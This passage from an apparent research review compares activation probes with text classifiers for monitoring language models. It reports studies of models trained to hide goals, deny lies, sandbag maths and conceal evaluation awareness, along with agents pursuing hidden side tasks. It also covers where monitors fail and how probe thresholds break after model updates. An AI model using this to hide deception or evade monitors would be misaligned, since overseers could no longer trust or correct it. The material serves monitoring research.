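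The probe after the reasoning used activations from everything the model had just written, but the text classifier still had only the prompt. The reasoning may well have stated the decision, and a text classifier that read it could then have done about as well. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and jumped only at the end. This fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the model reached its decision late. The test had only 196 examples.

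Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. It gives a cleaner comparison because the model hadn't written anything before its answer that the text classifier could have missed. Just before the model answered, a probe had an AUC of 0.997 and a classifier using word counts had an AUC of 0.621. But the probe was predicting a one-token answer, and a text monitor could have waited for that token and read it.

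*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that filtering out the tokens that gave the behaviour away lowered probes' AUCs by 0.08 to 0.38. A text baseline without access to those tokens would make an unfiltered probe look better by a similar amount.

### Language models as baselines

Few published comparisons test probes against strong text baselines, though McKenzie and colleagues went further than most. By AUC, their probes on Llama 3.3 70B beat a fine-tuned Gemma model with 12 billion parameters but lost to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion, so a paper that included only one of these baselines would have reported a clear win or a clear loss for the probes.

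After extra training on examples from the same sources as the test data, their probes also overtook a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. But the prompted model got no such examples, so the improvement may come from the labeled data rather than from access to activations. A fairer comparison would be with a text model fine-tuned on those examples. The fine-tuned models in the main comparison have at most 12 billion parameters, while the guarded model has 70 billion.

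### Is a cheap keyword detector worth having?

A word-count classifier takes as little compute as a probe, so low compute is not a reason to accept a probe that reads surface cues. The classifier needs about one addition per word, works with any model, and can run before the guarded model starts. If a probe detects only vocabulary, the lab may as well count words and avoid retraining a probe for each new model.

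The case for a probe is stronger when it beats word counts and only chooses what a larger monitor reads. To send that monitor 95% of harmful exchanges, a first stage with an AUC of 0.73 must also send it 78% of harmless traffic, compared with the 43% calculated earlier for an AUC of 0.90. A probe may also cope better with disguised text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned to use character ciphers. Those ciphers would defeat a list of ordinary words.

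False alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous are tolerable when a probe only decides what to send to a second monitor. If such prompts made up 1% of traffic, Tsatsos's probes would send an extra 2,900 to 4,200 requests per million to the second monitor, which would cost $29 to $42 at one cent each. If the probes blocked those requests instead, they would refuse the same number of harmless requests. Many would come from people like biologists, whose technical terms set off ordinary probes, according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*.

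Even in triage, a probe that relies on surface cues can create a lot of extra work. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send 315,000 of every million documents to a second check, compared with 74,000 for the retrained one. Missed attacks are a worse problem. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43%, which is too few for a first stage, however little compute it takes.

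Low compute use isn't a reason to add a probe to a text classifier, because the classifier already reads the words. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives the most encouraging evidence for adding one. It uses a probe on a safety classifier's own activations to find that classifier's mistakes. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probe caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A text method that counts words and character sequences caught 7% to 56%, and was at least 21 percentage points behind the probe in every combination. The text method's main setting was left at its default. Better tuning probably wouldn't close a gap that wide, but a second language model reading the same text might.

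## Detecting behaviour that the text does not reveal

Even a strong language model can't detect behaviour from a transcript that contains no evidence of it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this a central argument for white-box access. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics, and to deny doing so on purpose unless the user gives a password. Someone who reads only the denial can't tell it from an honest model's denial. But the lying model may represent the truth internally, and a probe might detect that.

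This doesn't contradict Gao's proof that an ideal classifier with all the text can't do worse than an ideal probe, because an ideal classifier for this particular model would already label the denial as false. A real lab has no labelled examples of an undiscovered secret, so a probe can help only if it is trained on known lies and then detects an unknown one. The FAR.AI team admits that such generalisation may be harder for probes than for text monitors built on language models.

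### Two kinds of falsehood

*Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study from FAR.AI, tests whether probes can generalise in this way. It looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes but believes to be false. A model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the study accepts any of three kinds of evidence: the fact appears in the conversation, the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model had training that it could do well on only by learning the fact.

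A falsehood is contextual if the conversation contains evidence against it. For example, if a tool reports that a test failed and the agent tells the user it passed, a careful reader can catch the lie. Other falsehoods are introspective, such as when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal. To catch these, the reader would have to know what the model believes about itself.

The right baseline for a lie-detecting probe depends on whether the text reveals the lie. A text classifier can in principle catch every falsehood that the context exposes, so a probe has to be more accurate or use less compute. If an honest model and a lying one make the same statement, a classifier that reads only the statement can't beat chance, so outperforming it proves little. More useful baselines in that case are a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and a direct question to the model.

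The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, because those labels hold for any model. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't succeed just by learning that "Yes" is honest.

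All four probe designs read six layers. The simplest averages the outputs of six linear probes, one per layer, at a single token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The EFC probe reads the whole last exchange and uses both the average activations and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that first compares tokens with one another, then compares layers. On a model with 397 billion parameters, the linear design has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe about 7.3 million.

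To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores. Subtracting cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

### Agents whose actions are visible

The study tests the probes on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent does ordinary work and in some runs also pursues a hidden side task. The best probes had AUCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. Those monitors received the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but not its written reasoning.

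These are mostly contextual falsehoods, since the agent's actions are in the transcript. The probes' lead in AUC is small, but their lead in recall at a 1% false positive rate is large. These are the BashArena results for the EFC probe and two text monitors on the same steps:

| Agent | EFC probe: AUC, recall | Claude Haiku 5.5: AUC, recall | Agent monitoring itself: AUC, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
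| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980, 73% | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972, 66% | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, none |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991, 92% | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% |

Part of this gap arises because the text monitors write their scores as numbers from 0 to 100 and often write 100. If more than 1% of harmless steps get the top score, no threshold gives a 1% false positive rate and recall counts as zero, as happened when Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself. Averaging several answers might fix this. On SHADE-Arena with Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe caught 79% of side-task steps at a 5% false positive rate, while Haiku caught 89%.

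The probes also had two advantages unrelated to activations. The researchers trained them on about 153,000 labelled transcripts but only prompted the text monitors. The text monitors also didn't receive the system prompt containing the agent's secret instruction, which was presumably still in the agent's context when the probe read its activations. The instruction shows what to look for, though it isn't enough to label each step, because steps before the side task begins count as harmless. A text classifier trained on FIBS and given the system prompt would be a much stronger baseline.

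The choice of follow-up question also affects how well the probes work. On BashArena, the researchers asked whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task", because the more general question raised too many false alarms. With the general question, every probe's AUC on Qwen3.5-397B falls by 0.03 to 0.06, which would put the EFC probe below Haiku. A lab that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may have to use the general question.

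A 1% false positive rate per step is also high for long tasks. The Qwen runs on BashArena averaged 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, nearly half of honest runs of that length would raise at least one. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower that share, but *Telling FIBS* warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

The researchers left out monitors that read the agent's reasoning because future models may not reason in readable text. A lab whose models still reason in readable text should include such a monitor in its baseline. The published comparison doesn't show whether a probe would add anything to that baseline.

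### The same denial from two models

The hidden-goal tests come closer to the case the FAR.AI team had in mind. In the most striking test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both deny having it. The transcripts look alike with the models' reasoning removed, but the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on data like its training data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

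Two fine-tuned models produce somewhat different activations whatever they say, so a probe could in theory tell them apart without detecting lies. Other tests reduce this worry by comparing statements from the same model. Each of eight models falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUC was between 90% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately did badly at maths. The probe seems to have learned something about lying that carries over to secrets absent from its training data.

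That result is impressive, but two details reduce its practical value. First, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't, then hid the reasoning from the probe. The reasoning monitor would therefore have scored perfectly on these examples, so the test can't show that a probe catches lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

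Second, a very simple method did about as well as the axial probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the admitting and denying replies. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, although all eight had been trained to deny their goals. It requires the model's output probabilities but no labelled data. The two methods may catch different lies, which a lab could check by measuring how much adding the probe to this score raises the AUC.

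### Weaker results on the same models

Seven of those eight models came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers had got much worse results from probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

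| Detector | Instructed to lie: balanced accuracy | Trained to lie: balanced accuracy | Trained to lie: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

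Part of the probes' failure came from their thresholds. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, but the probe that read the answer reached only 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold didn't suit the new data. They also found an error in the published threshold code for an earlier version of this probe. Correcting it cut the reported recall at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

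The better results in *Telling FIBS* may come from more varied training data. Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe on lies about which country a famous city is in, whereas the FIBS data comes from 28 sources. Larger probes that read several layers may also have helped. The early failure therefore doesn't show that probes can't detect lies, though even the better probes did poorly on some of the same models.

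### Does the monitor need the original computation?

A live probe has access to the computation that produced the answer, which a monitor reading the transcript later does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this access helps.

Researchers gave four open models questions with two possible one-word answers and switched off written reasoning. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and the user hinted at an answer. In the other, run on only two of the models, an agent accepted or rejected a proposed code change after reading a planted note with an instruction to accept it. The researchers also ran each question without the hint or note. They kept the cases where the model gave the suggested answer, and trained monitors to predict whether it would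 have answered differently without the suggestion. The transcript doesn't show this, because the visible answer is the same either way.

Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the exchange had ended, so it could read the model's computation without changing it. As a check, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to report which had been done, although this could not be determined from the text.

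The researchers then trained one monitor on the original computation and three more on altered replays of the same exchange. One replay paraphrased the user's text, and in the agent task it also changed the format of the tool's reply. Another kept the exact words but pasted the whole conversation into a single message. The last kept the words and layout but added a system prompt saying that this was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with the original computation, averaged over five training runs:

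| Task and model | Advantage over pasted replay | Over replay with new system prompt | Over paraphrased replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes, Qwen3-14B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Anecdotes, Qwen3-32B | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.074 |
| Anecdotes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| Anecdotes, Gemma-4-31B | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Code changes, Qwen3-14B | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Code changes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

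The original computation always had the highest average, but it never beat the best replay by more than 0.014. On the anecdotes, monitors trained on the original reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so most of what they detected was still detectable in the replays. For Gemma-4-12B on that task, the original's leads over the pasted replay and the replay with a new system prompt could be due to chance.

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, even a small gain in AUROC, from 0.956 to 0.970, raises recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 53% to 63%.

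The advantage was often larger on unstable examples, the 13% to 17% of the anecdote test sets where paraphrasing the question changed the label. The model gave the suggested answer in both versions, so its answer without the hint must have depended on the wording, and these were probably close decisions. All the monitors did worse on these examples, but those trained on the original computation did best on every model.

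A simpler method, which needs no training, uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer. A weak preference suggests that the hint changed the answer. This method had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the anecdotes as a whole, but on one model its AUC was 0.275 lower for the unstable examples than for the stable ones. On the code task with Qwen3-14B, its AUC was 0.38 lower than the trained monitor's. Asking the models directly whether the hint had changed their answer gave AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.80 on the anecdotes, so self-report works much less well here than in the hidden-goal tests.

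In all four conditions, the monitor reads the activations of the model whose behaviour it has to predict, so these results do not compare probes with outside text classifiers. Even in the pasted replay, that model processes the conversation again and may react to the hint much as it did the first time. An outside classifier would have to learn the model's tendencies from labelled examples. The small differences in the table therefore show that a replay is nearly as good as the original run, but not whether a text classifier could match either.

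The finding is useful for a lab that stores conversations but not activations, because it can replay the text later and lose little, although this requires another pass through the guarded model. *Telling FIBS* also relies on replays for its main Qwen and Nemotron results, because adding the follow-up question removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the conversation and the model has to process the shortened text again.

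### Tools that describe activations

Other white-box tools are meant to explain what activations mean instead of giving a score. They could help when there are no labels to train a probe. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks it down into labelled features.

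The researchers first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and, with or without one of the tools, predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions about either of the two models tested. The tools also did not improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

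The tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the cause in 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. This suggests that these models had no special access to their own workings, or at least none that this training brought out.

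Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on thousands of labelled answers to one narrow question, while these tools had no training on the task. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against general explanations of activations than against probes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues in response that activation methods can still show which internal representations carry an intervention's effect. That requires changing the activations and observing the effect. Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out because it would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict.

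*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised success to 58%. White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% on average on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered success by about four percentage points.

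The baseline matters here too. In one audit, the investigator detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With each of two black-box tools, the investigator detected it in 15. The audit examined whole models rather than single exchanges, so it provides little evidence of how well a trained probe would monitor live traffic.

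### Planted secrets and natural deception

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known secret so that they can check a detector's results. These models may be easier to catch than models that deceive without being trained to. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave a concept active in a model even when nothing in the prompt refers to it, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. The natural behaviours in their study depended on details of the prompt, and no concept stood out in this way.

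Model organisms can also be harder to catch, because a model may learn to recite a denial without believing that it is false. A probe that detects no lie in such a model may be correct. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to keep secrets and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. One model that supposedly believed its user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

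A probe's failures can be hard to interpret. When a probe missed the denials of a model that did badly at maths on purpose, FAR.AI researchers argued that the model might not believe it had that goal when asked. In support, they showed that the probe's AUC rises from 63% to 93% once the conversation includes an example of the behaviour. But in earlier tests by Cooney and colleagues, models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The FAR.AI test also kept only denials where the model's reasoning had revealed the lie. Perhaps the model's activations represent the goal while it reasons, but not when it processes the denial without that reasoning. If so, a probe applied only to the denial would miss a real lie.

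The eighth hidden-goal model steers business customers towards a fictional company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its lies to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. A lab that tests a model only in settings where it behaves normally could wrongly conclude that it has no hidden goal.

The training method also affects what white-box tools find. Sheshadri and colleagues report average success rates of 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that one white-box tool detected less in models with a planted gender bias when they had kept more of their general chat quality (correlation −0.40). The tool detected more in models with a planted race bias when they had learned the bias more accurately (+0.49). Nobody knows which training method, if any, produces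 models similar to one that learned to deceive by itself.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to study a more natural case. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested without mentioning it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer when it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then checked whether white-box tools built on the original model could predict the sign before it appeared. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, and the best activation oracle setting had 0.63. A tool that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72. The researchers selected these best results on the same data, so the figures slightly overstate performance. A probe trained on the sign itself might do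 much better, but a model that hasn't been trained to add the sign provides no such label.

*Telling FIBS* includes one test on lies that its researchers hadn't planted. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and all four probes detected these with AUCs of at least 98% on every model but the smallest, so probes can catch lies that come from ordinary training. But the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had enough knowledge to identify the falsehoods by reading the answers, so a well-informed text classifier could catch them too.

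Another test in the study uses neither planted secrets nor labels from a text reader. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards a different answer. If the model switched without mentioning the hint, they counted the new answer as a lie. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe was almost perfect, but so was asking the model and comparing the probabilities of its replies. The probe was clearly better only on three of the smaller models.

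## How added value fades and what upkeep costs

A probe that improves detection may stop doing so when the developer releases the next version of the model, because the probe's weights fit only one model's activations and further training can change what those activations represent. A text classifier takes text as input, so a developer can reuse it more easily when the model changes.

### Twelve updates to two models

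Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated models.

Five of the updates were quantizations, which store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven were fine-tunes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. One of these, called QLoRA, fine-tuned a model that was already quantized. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this made 2,520 tests:

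| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | none |
| LoRA | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests. The probes for requests the model should refuse had large drops in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning had retrained how the model refuses.

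The drop in AUC understates how much performance falls at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUC but about 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. Each test had at most about 150 harmless examples, so the recall figures are noisy.

Duan also tried to predict the losses from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update new to the predictor, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the predictor did only slightly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). A lab with a handful of probes can test them all instead of predicting their losses.

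The probes were easy to repair. In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved, and retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan's preferred method needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. A probe only had to regain half its lost AUC or get back above 0.70 to count as repaired, but the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to their original 0.855.

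### Thresholds can fail while the AUC holds

A probe can become unusable after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with 16 publicly released successors. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by 0.006. On a million harmless exchanges, that increase would produce about 141,000 more false alarms, which would cost about $705,000 to review at $5 each.

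An update to another model had the opposite effect. Recall dropped from 74% to 37%, and the AUC again hardly moved. This failure is harder to notice, because reviewers just see fewer alerts.

In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor's false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases when a chat version or a newer base model replaced a base model (one trained only to continue text). In nine other tests, most of which replaced one chat model with another, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to the updates a lab makes, but Shire and Kim also changed how the models processed the prompts between the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

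To fix the threshold, a lab can score 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and choose a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Recall didn't always recover, and in the worst case it ended at 63%, compared with 71% before the update.

Duan's repair doesn't replace this step. Shire and Kim fitted conversion matrices of this kind, and one version missed the target false positive rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Another version missed it by that much in 13.

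Shire and Kim found that updates change the spread of a probe's scores as well as their average. If a lab combines these scores with a text classifier's in a weighted average, a wider spread gives the probe more influence on the decision. The lab may then have to refit the weights, which requires labelled harmful exchanges.

### Carrying a probe to another model

Tsatsos found much smaller losses than Duan, although the models appear to have changed more. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that another company had trained on answers from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Changes in AUC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

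The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base and distilled models. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC well, partly because movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights does not affect its output. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

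Layer choice may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Duan tested six fixed layers, including some that a lab would never use, while Tsatsos picked the best layer for each model. Shire and Kim also saw changes of at most 0.006 at the layers they had chosen, but losses of up to 0.11 at others. The two studies also used different tasks and updates, so a lab shouldn't assume that its probe will keep working after an update.

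Ordinary probes don't transfer between unrelated models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activation vectors are the same length, and the probes did no better than chance.

Their alternative describes each exchange by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. The new model processes the anchors once. For each exchange, the monitor then computes the angle between the exchange's activations and each anchor's, and the probe takes this list of angles as input. Since every model can produce such a list, the probe carries over to the new model without new labels.

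On two datasets of unsafe answers, these probes had AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the model they came from. On other models in the same study, the AUCs fell to 0.864 and 0.836. On three newer models from outside the original group, the AUCs ranged from 0.575 to 0.876.

Even the first of those drops would remove most of a probe's added value. The earlier text classifier has an AUC of 0.95. If its scores and the probe's are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, adding a probe with an AUC of 0.949 would raise recall at a 1% false positive rate by 14 percentage points, but adding one with an AUC of 0.864 would raise it by less than 2.

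### The baseline changes too

Medical researchers recheck a risk model on patients from other hospitals and later years, a step called external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one such study shows only how the model performs in one place, period and group of patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a coronary heart disease model that overestimated risk by amounts that varied substantially between settings.

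Good average results can still leave a lot of uncertainty. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which researchers tested on 10,014 patients from 12 studies. On average, the model predicted 1.02 cases for every actual case, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.32.

Probes need rechecking more often than clinical prediction models because the meaning of a probe's inputs can change with each release of the monitored model, whereas blood pressure means the same thing in every hospital. *Validation of prediction models* recommends that when two models predict about equally well, researchers prefer the one that is more stable across times and places. By that rule, a second text classifier that adds as much as a probe would be the better choice, unless it costs too much to run.

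Added value also changes when the lab replaces the text classifier with a better one or retrains it on the attacks it missed. A new guarded model may refuse more requests, which changes the mix of harmful exchanges left to catch. The next table uses the earlier example, with an AUC of 0.95 for the text classifier, 0.90 for the probe and a correlation of 0.5. It assumes the lab refits the combination each time.

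| | Recall, text classifier alone | Recall with probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50.0% | 54.7% | 4.7 |
| Probe loses 0.037 of AUC, the median for LoRA | 50.0% | 51.6% | 1.6 |
| Text classifier improves to an AUC of 0.97 | 63.1% | 65.2% | 2.2 |
| Both | 63.1% | 63.5% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the probe still has an AUC of 0.86 and the text classifier is better than before, but the probe has lost about nine-tenths of its added value. A lab that tested only the probe after each release would miss this loss, so it has to measure the added value again whenever either monitor changes.

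Attackers who adapt can make both kinds of monitor less effective. Once a probe is in use, they will look for attacks that get past both the probe and the text classifier, so the two monitors' misses will overlap more than in the original test. A static test set therefore tends to overstate the probe's added value.

### How many labels a new probe needs

Retraining a probe for a new model doesn't always require new labels. Wu and Wei write that each new model needs both a retrained probe and new labels, but their own study used the same six labelled datasets for 20 models. If a label describes the text, such as whether a request is harmful, a lab can run the old examples through the new model and train the probe on the new activations. The lab does need new examples when the label describes what the model did, such as whether it lied, because the new model will behave differently.

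When new labels are necessary, larger models need fewer. Wu and Wei fitted a formula for a probe's error, meaning 1 minus its AUC:

$$E = E_{\min} + (0.5 - E_{\min})\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of labels, $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, and $B$ is a constant for each task and model family. $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and it falls as models grow. The formula predicts that a probe judging whether statements are true needs 14,900 labels to reach an AUC of 0.87 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 on a 14-billion-parameter one. With the constants fitted to the whole Qwen2.5 family, it predicts that a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 2,100.

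There may be fewer than ten real examples of serious misuse to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. On spam, having a language model write extra positives helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but writing ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

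These results suggest that ten positive examples may be enough to train a probe, though spam is an easy concept and the larger set of negatives slightly lowered recall on spam from a different source. Testing the probe takes many more positives, because a lab needs about a thousand harmful exchanges to confirm a five-point gain in recall.

### The yearly bill

Upkeep costs depend on how much work each release needs. Suppose a label costs $5, an engineer costs $150 an hour, and every release needs 2,000 new test labels. Repairing the old probe takes 40 engineering hours. Retraining takes 160 hours and $7,000 of computing, and may also need 7,230 new training labels.

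For the benefit, take the earlier case in which a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a catch is worth $5,000. With both systems at their best thresholds, the probe adds 5.7 net catches per million exchanges, worth $28,500. With four releases a year, the lab breaks even at these volumes:

| Work at each release | Cost per release | Cost per year | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|
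| Repair without new training labels | $16,000 | $64,000 | 2.2 million exchanges |
| Retraining on old labels | $41,000 | $164,000 | 5.8 million |
| Retraining on new labels | $77,000 | $309,000 | 10.8 million |

A developer that serves a billion exchanges a year gains $28.5 million, and even the most expensive upkeep costs about 1% of that. This developer should worry much more about whether the gain has faded than about the cost of upkeep.

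A developer with 5 million exchanges gains $142,500 a year from the probe before upkeep. It keeps $78,500 of that if repair is enough, but loses $21,500 a year if it has to retrain on old labels and $166,000 if it needs new ones. If the probe's gain shrinks by two-thirds, the break-even volumes triple and even repair costs this developer more than the probe is worth. Updating its model once a year instead of four times would cut the upkeep by three-quarters. The developer would still have to build the system first. If that cost $1 million, as assumed earlier for a large service, the $78,500 a year left after repairs with four updates would take almost 13 years to pay it back.

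Each model needs its own probe, so volume has to be counted per model. A large company's rarely used model can have as little volume as a small developer's only model.

Upkeep matters even more when a probe's only purpose is to save money. If the probe saves one cent per exchange, retraining on new labels pays for itself at 31 million exchanges a year. If the text classifier it replaces costs only a hundredth of a cent per exchange, the break-even volume rises to 3.1 billion, and the developer with a billion exchanges a year would lose about $209,000 annually.

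## What evidence a lab should require before deployment

Medical researchers collect evidence about a new marker in stages, so that a large, expensive trial happens only after smaller studies have gone well. In 2001, Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, described five stages for tests that screen apparently healthy people. Each has a rough equivalent for monitors:

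| Stage | Cancer screening | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Compare tumours with healthy tissue | Train probes on plainly harmful and harmless exchanges |
| Known disease | Test blood from diagnosed patients and from people without cancer | Test the probe on known attacks and ordinary traffic |
| Stored samples | Test blood taken years before diagnosis | Score old exchanges from accounts later caught misusing the model |
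| Live screening | Screen people and examine those who test positive | Score live traffic and read what the probe flags |
| Effect on deaths | Assign people at random to screening or no screening | Measure whether fewer people get harmful help |

Stored samples matter because a test can work on people who are already ill and still fail on the people it is meant for. Pepe and colleagues give the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. Collections of attacks have a similar fault, since they contain attacks that somebody noticed or that red-teamers wrote. The attacks a lab most needs to catch may look different.

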